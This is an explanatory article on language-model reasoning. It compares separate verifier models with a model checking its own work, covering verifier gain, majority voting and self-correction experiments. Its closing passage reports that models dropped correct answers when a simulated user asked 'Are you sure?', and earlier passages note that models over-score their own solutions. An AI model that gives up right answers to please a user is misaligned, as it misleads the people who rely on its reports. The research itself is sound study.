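# Separate verifier models versus single-model self-verification in language model reasoning

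## How language models generate, check and correct an answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one small piece at a time, and when the question calls for reasoning, it can write out its working first. The working may contain mistakes, so it has to be checked, either by the model that wrote it or by a second model trained or chosen for the purpose. Developers use both arrangements, and it is not obvious how much the second model adds. The comparison also bears on an older question from the study of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking: whether a process that performs a task (the object level) can monitor itself or needs a distinct meta-level to do so.

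The generator is the model that produces a candidate solution. The verifier judges the candidate without access to the correct answer, and can be a trained model, a prompted model or an ordinary program. In self-verification, the same model generates and judges the candidate.

Take a short problem. A shop has 4 crates of 15 apples. It throws out 12 rotten apples and packs the rest into bags of 6. How many bags does it fill? Suppose a model writes:

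1. 4 × 15 = 60 apples.
2. 60 − 12 = 42 good apples.
3. 42 ÷ 6 = 7 bags.

Step 2 is wrong. There are 48 good apples, and they fill 8 bags.

### How a model writes an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two things determine which token comes next. One is the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training has set and that stay fixed while the model answers. The other is its context, meaning all the text in front of it at that moment: the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the context and starts again, until it picks a special token that ends the text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives a longer account for readers with no technical background. As a formula, the probability of a text of n tokens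 is a product in which every token depends on all the tokens before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The picking involves chance. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy case in which the context is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary holds three words. The model gives "cat" a raw score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the program draws a word at those odds. A setting called temperature divides the scores beforehand. At temperature 0.5 the chance of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.50. (The paper has 0.90 and 0.46 here, which do not follow from its own formula.)

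Likewise, in the apples example, if a model assigns "48" a probability of 0.95 after "60 − 12 =" and "42" a probability of 0.03, about one run in thirty will contain the planted error, "42", even though the model and the question are the same each time.

A model's answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and a change in batch size changes the order in which the hardware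 adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded.

The three numbered lines about apples are a short chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Writing it out helps because each intermediate result enters the context, where later steps can use it. Mistakes carry forward for the same reason. Once "42" is in the text, the most likely continuation divides 42 by 6. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used eight open models and restarted wrong solutions partway through. Restarts from before the first error reached the right answer two to four times as often as restarts that left the error in place. Part of that difference may come from easier problems, since the models chose the restart points themselves and an error that is easy to find may also be easy to fix.

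### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Marking the apple solution can involve three tasks. Detection is judging that the solution is wrong, location is identifying the error in step 2, and repair is producing a solution that ends in 8. The term "self-correction" often covers all three, but a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Locating an error usually means finding the first wrong step, because later steps can be hard to classify. Step 3, for example, is sound arithmetic on a false premise, and two careful markers could disagree about whether it is an error. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, avoids this problem by requiring only the position of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none.

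A solution can contain mistakes and still reach the right answer. If the model had gone on to write 42 ÷ 6 = 8, its two mistakes would have cancelled out. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake in each, mostly by hand. Of 300 solutions to logical-deduction puzzles, 45 had the right final answer, but 294 contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 had a faulty step. A verifier trained only on final answers would classify all 39 as correct.

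Tyen and colleagues tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the exact step where a mistake occurred, with an accuracy of 52.87%. To test fixing, they told PaLM 2 where the mistake was, had it write a different step there and let it continue. Depending on the task, between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers became correct, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. They concluded that finding the mistake was the bottleneck.

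Those results come from 2023 models on rather artificial tasks, and the way a model lays out its work also affects how well it locates an error. When Samanta and colleagues had models write one labelled thought at a time, the models placed the error at or before its true position in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% for ordinary running text. Three stronger models judged the true position, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures.

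In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when given a reference solution. A corrected version of the student's own working helped much more, presumably because its steps correspond to the student's.

A model can even correct a wrong answer without recognising that it is wrong. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong. When Li told it to check its work and correct any errors, it reached the right answer on 43 of the 148. Solving a problem again sometimes produces the right answer. The evidence is thin, as it comes from three older models, and Li tried the instruction only on wrong solutions, so the experiment could not measure how many right answers it would have made wrong.

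### What a verdict is for

A verifier's verdict may be a yes or no, or a score, and may apply to a whole solution or to each step. The simplest way to use verdicts is rejection sampling, in which the generator produces solutions until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with a limit of ten attempts and kept the last attempt if the verifier accepted none.

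Suppose a generator gets the apple problem right in 60 of 100 attempts, and a verifier accepts 54 of those 60 and also 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted solutions, 54 are right, or 82%. Rejection sampling approaches that accuracy as the number of allowed attempts grows. The rise from 60% to 82% is one way to measure the gap between generating and verifying. The verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepts, is 12 in 40, or 30%. (Samanta and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, flagging a right solution as wrong.) A verifier that accepted 90% of both right and wrong solutions would leave accuracy at 60%, however many attempts were allowed.

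Best-of-N instead scores the N solutions that the generator samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Extra samples help only if the scores track correctness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that extra samples can do harm when the verifier is weak, because a larger set is more likely to include a confidently wrong solution that gets the highest score.

Revision sends the solution back to the generator, with or without a note on where the error is. The risk is that revision makes a correct solution wrong. When Samanta and colleagues had models check their own work with a single call, revision made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy would lose 6.5 percentage points and gain 2.5.

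Unlike the steps above, reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights. The generator writes many solutions, each receives a reward (often 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise), and training adjusts the weights to make text like the rewarded solutions more probable. If a verifier supplies the reward, its mistakes also affect the generator's later answers. For example, a verifier that accepts the incorrect step "60 − 12 = 42" trains the generator to write it.

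### Majority vote

Self-consistency is an alternative that needs no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples several solutions from the model, ignores the working and keeps the most common final answer. If five attempts at the apple problem end in 8, 7, 8, 8 and 10, the answer is 8. This relies on correct solutions reaching the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers.

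Sampling 40 answers per question and choosing the most common one raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. An earlier system that paired a version of GPT-3 with a trained verifier of equal size had reached 55%. PaLM scored higher than that with a single attempt, so the two results are little evidence of whether voting works better than a verifier.

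In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy barely changed, at 74.1%, because the model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions. They thought this helped explain why other teams had trained separate models to rank solutions, since the generator's own probabilities were little help in distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

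Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it works better for arithmetic than for essays. It also fails when most attempts share a mistake. If the model usually misreads the problem as saying that every crate has 12 rotten apples, most attempts will give 2 bags as the answer, and drawing more samples will only make that answer look more certain. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) combines voting with verification by weighting each vote by a trained verifier's estimate of how likely the solution is to be right, so a correct answer can win with a minority of the votes.

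### Four ways for a checker to be separate

"Separate verifier" sounds like a plain description, but a checker can differ from a generator in at least four respects, and they come apart.

A checker can differ from the generator in training, weights, context or evidence. Its training differs if it learned from other examples or toward another goal, such as scoring solutions instead of writing them. Further training gives a model new weights, but two models can have different weights and much the same training. With the same weights, a model still gives different probabilities when its input opens with a request to find mistakes and leaves out the history of the solution. The checker has different evidence if it has information the generator lacked, such as the result of running a program or a calculator's answer of 48 for 60 − 12.

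Four common arrangements differ on these scales. A trained reward model is a verifier that has learned to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to score a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, and a process reward model learns to score each step. For example, the verifier in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* is a small language model with an extra output that gives the probability that an answer is right. Its training examples were solutions labeled by whether their final answer matched the known one.

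A second off-the-shelf model is a general-purpose model prompted to judge answers. Lu and colleagues used such models and distinguished checking across model families, such as Llama and Qwen, from checking within one family. In their self-verification condition, the same model solves the problem and checks the answer. For the check, it receives the problem and its own answer with new instructions, as if in a new conversation.

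Finally, a model may re-read its work mid-answer, without a separate checking step. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Their presence doesn't prove that a model checked its work or that the check worked.

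| Arrangement | Training | Weights | Context | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | Trained to judge | Different | Different | Nothing new |
| Second off-the-shelf model | Different history, general purpose | Different | Different | Nothing new |
| Same model, new conversation | Same | Same | Different | Nothing new |
| Re-reading mid-answer | Same | Same | Same, still growing | Nothing new |

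The last column is the same for all four because any of them can be given new evidence. A model that calls a calculator partway through its chain of thought gains evidence but remains "single" in every other respect. A reward model that began as a copy of the generator has new training and new weights, but may still receive only the solution as input. Most working systems fall somewhere on a range between "separate" and "single".

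The kind of checker a system needs depends on the error. A calculator will catch the error in step 2 whenever it is used there, but it will miss the misreading that put 12 rotten apples in every crate, because the arithmetic (60 − 48 = 12) is correct. Catching the misreading requires a checker that reads the question differently. A model with different weights, or the same model in a fresh context, might do that.

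## The gap between generating and verifying

The idea that a model can improve by checking itself rests on a short argument:

1. Checking a solution is easier than finding one.
2. Language models inherit this advantage.
3. Their verdicts therefore separate right from wrong on their own outputs.
4. So filtering a model's outputs by its own verdicts raises its accuracy.

Developers would like models to be able to verify their own work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that human labels are expensive, and that the developer of a leading model has no stronger model to check its work.

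The last step of the argument is arithmetic. It is worth doing first, because it shows how good the verdicts have to be.

### What a verdict is worth

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the verifier's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the generator's accuracy. Write *a* for the generator's accuracy, *t* for the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts and *e* for its false positive rate. Then

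$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,e} - a$$

Suppose the generator in the apple example is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 right and 20 wrong, so its precision is 54/74, or about 0.73, and the gain is 0.13. If its false positive rate is 0.2 instead of 0.5, it accepts only 8 wrong solutions, which raises its precision to about 0.87 and the gain to 0.27.

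| False positive rate | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54 | 36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 54 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 54 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by *t*/*e*, where *t* is the rate at which the verifier accepts right solutions and *e* is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. An accuracy of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 0.9/0.5 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, which is an accuracy of 73%. Filtering raises accuracy whenever *t* is greater than *e*.

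Filtering a generator's solutions with a verifier improves accuracy if the verifier accepts right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. The verifier doesn't have to be better at checking than the generator is at solving. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. The verifier is correct in only 86% of cases, but filtering still raises accuracy from 90% to 94%. If a generator is instead right 10% of the time and a verifier rejects 95% of solutions at random, the verifier is also correct in 86% of cases, but filtering leaves accuracy at 10%.

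False positive rates can be high in practice. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 buggy school Python programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback, a false positive rate above 0.75. Keeping only the answers accepted by a verifier with those rates would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, raising accuracy from 60% to roughly 66%.

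The formula for verifier gain can overstate the improvement because it pools accepted solutions from all problems. Suppose a generator gets one problem right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every solution to the first problem and a random tenth of the solutions to the second. The verifier's precision is 83%, compared with an overall accuracy of 50%. But rejection sampling has to answer both problems, so it would still be right only half the time. Lu and colleagues compared predicted with observed gains for 144 generator-verifier pairs and found a correlation that was stronger with ten attempts than with three. This suggests the formula is at least useful for comparing pairs, although a correlation can be high even if the formula overstates every gain.

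### Defining and measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap avoids this weakness because Song and colleagues apply the filter within each problem and then average. For a problem *x*, the generator *f* writes solution *y* with probability *f*(*y*|*x*). The verifier *g* gives the solution a score, û, and a function *w* turns the score into a weight. The reweighted generator is

$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

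With a pass mark, *w* is 1 for solutions that reach it and 0 for the rest, which is ordinary filtering. If *J* is the average quality of a generator's outputs (here, accuracy), the gap is the improvement that the reweighting brings:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Setting *g* equal to *f* gives the gap for self-verification. For a single problem with yes-or-no verdicts, the gap equals the verifier gain.

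A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the most that was available there:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{J_x\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}\right]$$

Here *J*<sub>*x*</sub> is the average quality on problem *x*, and *U*<sub>max</sub> is the best possible score. In the worked example with a false positive rate of 0.5, the gain of 0.13 is about a third of the available 0.40.

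They measured both gaps on base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into chat assistants. Each model wrote 128 solutions per question and judged each solution once. In one method, the model gave a one-word verdict without reasoning, and the score was its probability of answering "Correct". In another, it wrote a short justification, then gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

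On the GSM8K word problems, yes-or-no verdicts with a justification gave 20 of 21 models small improvements, ranging from 0.16 to 4.07 percentage points. Qwen-1.5 72B, for example, went from 74.6% to 78.1%. One-word verdicts had more erratic effects. At one setting, they raised Qwen-1.5 7B's score by 7.4 points and lowered the 14B model's by 5.6.

Song and colleagues also write that small models cannot improve themselves, but their figures support this for only one of the three models they name. Qwen-1.5 0.5B had a negative gap in six of eight settings. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight, and Llama-2 7B never had a negative gap, although most of its gains were tiny.

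Their best-known finding is that the relative gap grows with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. When Qwen-1.5 models scored their own solutions from 1 to 10, with a pass mark of 8, the relative gap rose from 3.1% for the 1.8B model to 15.0% for the 72B model, although it was smaller for the 7B model than for the 4B model. The absolute gap showed no clear trend, and neither did the relative gap in Qwen's chat models.

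Some of this rise may be arithmetic. A verifier that always accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones has a relative gap of 7% when the generator's accuracy is 0.1, 32% when it is 0.6 and 42% when it is 0.9. So the relative gap can grow because a model solves more problems, even if it gets no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. But it is harder for a verifier to maintain those rates as the generator improves. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a larger verifier increased the gap and a larger generator reduced it, presumably because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot.

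### Tasks where checking is easier

Sudoku is a standard example of a task where checking is easier than solving. Checking a completed 4×4 grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirming that the starting digits are still there. Filling in the grid can take trial and error.

3SAT is similar. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a specified value. With 50 variables there are about a million billion possible assignments, but checking one only requires reading down the list. Every known method for solving 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. If a model instead answers that no assignment satisfies the conditions, there is no known quick way to confirm that in general.

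Similarly, it may be easy to check that a program sorted one list correctly but much harder to check that it will sort every list correctly. *The Verification Horizon* argues that the usual intuition that verifying is easier than generating is reversing for coding agents, whose complex programs are now easier to produce than to check reliably. Any test suite or judge only approximates what the user wanted.

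Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut comparable to those for Sudoku and 3SAT, though a more modest one exists. To test whether *AB* = *C* for *n*×*n* matrices, one can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results. This takes on the order of *n*² operations, compared with *n*³ for schoolbook multiplication, and repeating the test with new vectors makes a wrong product very unlikely to pass. A model that checks the product by recomputing it doesn't save any of these operations. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, verifier gains were higher on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics benchmarks than on matrix multiplication or tests of knowledge.

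### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Checking a factual answer seems to be no easier than producing one. To confirm that Paris is the capital of France, a model needs the same fact that it would need to answer the question. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly, depending on size, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than a point. Across all the model families, the change ranged from −2.3 to +0.8 points. These tests used only one-word verdicts, which had already been unreliable on arithmetic, and this weakens the evidence despite the number of models tested.

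Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between generating and verifying facts and studied how training produces it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training they asked the models to state the facts and, separately, to accept or reject proposed answers. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model.

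The gap reappeared when the models went on to learn unrelated facts. Their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, without stating that the old answer was wrong, the models stated the new answer but accepted both.

A likely reason for the gap between generating and verifying is that a verdict is a choice between two words, while an answer is a sequence of tokens chosen from the whole vocabulary. Psychologists have long studied a similar difference in people between recognising a name on a list and recalling it unaided.

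Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in more recent commercial models. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These percentages exaggerate the gap between generating and verifying, since guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an exact score. Even so, if those rates held for the model's own answers, discarding the answers it rejected would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

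The results of Song and colleagues are a reason to doubt that the rates would hold. In the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues, the wrong scores were altered versions of the right ones, not answers the model had given. A model already finds its own mistakes plausible, which makes them harder to reject. Another of their tests, which asked whether a song had held a certain position in the Billboard chart in a given week, also suggests this. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The gap for facts may therefore be much more useful to someone who already has two candidate answers than to a model filtering its own. The two groups used different models and questions, so this explanation is only a guess.

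### Whether models inherit the advantage

Even on tasks where checking is easier in principle, a language model still has to be able to do it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it can. The paper describes reasoning as a path of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. A generator has to find the whole path and keep it consistent over a long text, while a verifier only has to check the steps of an existing path. This account fits the arithmetic error in the apple problem, which a verifier can find by checking the line "60 − 12 = 42" alone. It fits the misreading of "12 rotten apples" less well, because every step after the misreading is valid.

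Sudoku is a good test of this gap, and the results are mixed. Song and colleagues gave models 288 puzzles on 4×4 grids. When Qwen-2 72B filtered its answers by its own verdicts, its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, a far larger improvement than on word problems. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the model would have been about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. Llama-3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, but most other models gained nothing, including the large Llama-2 and Llama-3 models.

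Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of mathematics being checked in pre-training and very little Sudoku. A simpler reason may also be that most of the models solved fewer than 3% of the puzzles, which left few right solutions for filtering to find. A verifier that accepts 90% of right grids and 50% of wrong ones would raise a generator's accuracy from 1% to only 1.8%. At such low accuracy, a gap near zero is weak evidence about whether a model can check a grid.

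*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, listed on the ICLR conference website, reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. This contradicts the idea that models are better at checking than at solving. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, the same bias that Ahmed and colleagues found. They also missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions, and did better when given explicit marking criteria.

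This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a model's verdict in place of the right answer. Filtering can still help, however. In the example with a 90% generator, the verifier was also less accurate than the generator but still improved the output.

Checking and solving also seem to draw on much the same ability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, across 12 benchmarks and 15 models. It found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions too. Verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and weak generators made errors that were easier to detect. Self-verification is therefore likely to be least reliable on hard problems, where a model most needs a check, and a stronger model has to catch subtler mistakes in its own work.

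### Verdicts on a model's own work

Models also tend to score their own solutions too highly. When Song and colleagues had models score their work from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. That may be reasonable for a model that gets three-quarters of the problems right, but not for one that gets most of them wrong. Lu and colleagues found similar leniency in their comparison of 37 models.

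The results of self-verification depend on how the developer asks for the verdict. A model's scores under different methods correlated only weakly, which means that the methods caught partly different errors. For Qwen-2 1.5B, one-word verdicts improved accuracy by 5.3 points, scores with a justification improved it by 2.8, and keeping only the solutions that passed both checks improved it by 7.7. Combining methods helped less when one of them was harmful on its own. One-word verdicts lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B, and it still lost more than five points when they were part of a combined filter. Still, the Qwen-2 result suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit of a second checker by giving the same model a second prompt.

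### Limits on self-filtering

Self-filtering brings in no information from outside the model, so there should be a limit to what it can achieve. Huang, Block and colleagues describe one in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They start with a self-reward, a score that a model can compute for any response without outside help, such as the probability it assigns to the response. Sharpening is any process that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. A fully sharpened model would always give the response that scores highest:

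$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Lowering the temperature does this crudely, one token at a time. Finding the best whole response is much harder because there are far too many possible responses to search. One way around this is self-training, where the model learns from its own high-scoring responses so it doesn't have to search for them each time.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each final answer to the apple problem counts as one response, and that the model gives the correct answer, 8, with probability 0.6, 7 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.1. Sharpening by probability raises its accuracy from 60% to 100%. If the model instead tends to misread the question and gives 2 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, sharpening lowers its accuracy from 40% to zero. Over a set of problems, the accuracy that sharpening approaches is the share of problems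 on which the model's most probable response is right.

The account assumes that self-reward tracks correctness. Huang and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, where a model can tell a good response from a bad one but has trouble producing the good one. They accept that nothing guarantees this in advance and cite earlier successes with self-improvement as evidence, but those successes are hard to interpret. When Song and colleagues trained 7B and 14B models on their own filtered solutions, accuracy rose by more than the filtering could explain, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the required format. PaLM's probabilities would have been a poor self-reward, because they barely differed between solutions in the majority-vote experiments.

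The account also holds only if the original model produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If the best response appears once in a thousand attempts, the model must generate about a thousand samples to produce it once.

Repeated rounds of self-training soon reach a limit. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes generate solutions, filter them using their own judgments and train on the rest, over several rounds. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all sizes. On a harder mathematics benchmark, it took about four. The solutions also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. Rare correct solutions had disappeared, and on some questions the models had settled on a wrong answer.

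To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the 7B model's training with two other verifiers. When they filtered its solutions using the known correct answers, the loss of variety disappeared. When they filtered with the 72B model, the loss remained, because the 72B model also accepted some wrong answers and the 7B model learned to repeat them.

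## Self-correction with and without outside feedback

A filter can only keep or discard answers the generator has already written. In self-correction, the model reviews its answer and writes another, which can fix a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Which happens more often depends heavily on the information the model receives between answers.

### Intrinsic self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named the strictest case "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model revises its own answer without outside information. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied sharpening.) In their setup, the model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, then answers again with the feedback in its context. Apart from the instructions, all the new text comes from the model.

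In the apple problem, a model corrects itself intrinsically if it re-reads its working and changes 42 to 48 without relying on a calculator or a second model's comments. An oracle label is a verdict from someone who already knows that the answer is 8. Experimenters can supply these labels because they have the answer key, but a user with a new problem doesn't.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, add that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the information available to the correction step. If a model can search the web only while revising, any improvement may just show that it should have searched before answering. Running code is different because a model has to write a program before it can test it.

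### When revision raises accuracy

Write *a* for the accuracy of the first answers, *b* for the chance that revision spoils a right answer and *c* for the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,c$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and revision spoils a right answer with probability *b* = 0.1 and fixes a wrong one with probability *c* = 0.3. On average, revision spoils 8 of the 80 right answers and fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 78%. Accuracy falls even though the model is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

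Revision raises accuracy only when *c*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *b* is the chance that revision makes a right answer wrong, and *c* is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. At 50% accuracy, *c* only has to be larger than *b*, but at 95% it has to be more than 19 times as large. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures *b* and *c* and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) defined them independently. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses them to explain how a small chance of making right answers wrong can cancel out all the corrections when most first answers are right.

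*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the formula round after round. If *b* and *c* stay the same, accuracy approaches

$$a^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

and the distance to that limit shrinks by a factor of 1 − *b* − *c* each round. In the example the limit is 75%. A model that starts at 80% falls to 78% and then 76.8%, while one that starts at 50% rises to 60% and then 66%. The same revision therefore helps a weak generator and harms a strong one. At the rates that Samanta and colleagues measured for a single checking call (*b* = 0.109, *c* = 0.062), the limit is only 36%. Real rates probably change between rounds, if only because the answers that are still wrong after several attempts tend to belong to harder questions.

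### How answer keys flattered self-correction

By the end of 2023, papers on two methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains from self-correction. In both methods, a program stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains, then removed this check, which they thought was causing the gains. In the resulting "intrinsic" version, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

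The experiments used math word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and questions from HotpotQA that require several facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions from memory. On all three datasets, they revised their answers up to twice.

| Model | Dataset | First answer | After two intrinsic rounds | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
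| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | – |
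| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | – |

Every score rose after self-correction with oracle labels and fell after self-correction without them. Oracle labels show whether an answer is correct, so revision stops at every correct answer. Accuracy can't fall because no correct answer is changed to a wrong one.

On multiple-choice questions, the labels also let a model succeed by elimination. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so guessing at random among the remaining four would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers within two attempts, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the labels, so nearly all of its gain could have come from guessing.

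The direction of the intrinsic results is clearer than their size. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so GPT-4-Turbo's fall on GSM8K amounts to three questions. The wording of the review prompt mattered. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when asked to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when asked to verify the answer and explain. Still, none of the three wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 restored accuracy to the level of the first answer.

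Weak first prompts had also made self-correction look more effective than it was. One task used to test another method, Self-Refine, required a model to write text using a given list of words. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 over seven model calls, but the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

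Self-correction should also be compared with other methods that use the same number of model calls. Huang and colleagues tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after one round, which took six responses in total, and 83.0% after two rounds, which took nine. Majority vote reached 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine. If anything, counting responses understates the computation debate uses, because each revision also has to process the other copies' answers.

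Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's first answer is already close to the best it can give. Asking the model to review that answer gives it no new information about the problem and may push it towards a different answer.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) studied 67,640 conversations in which one of ten models answered a classification question and a simulated user then challenged the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The drop depended on the wording of the challenge. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9.

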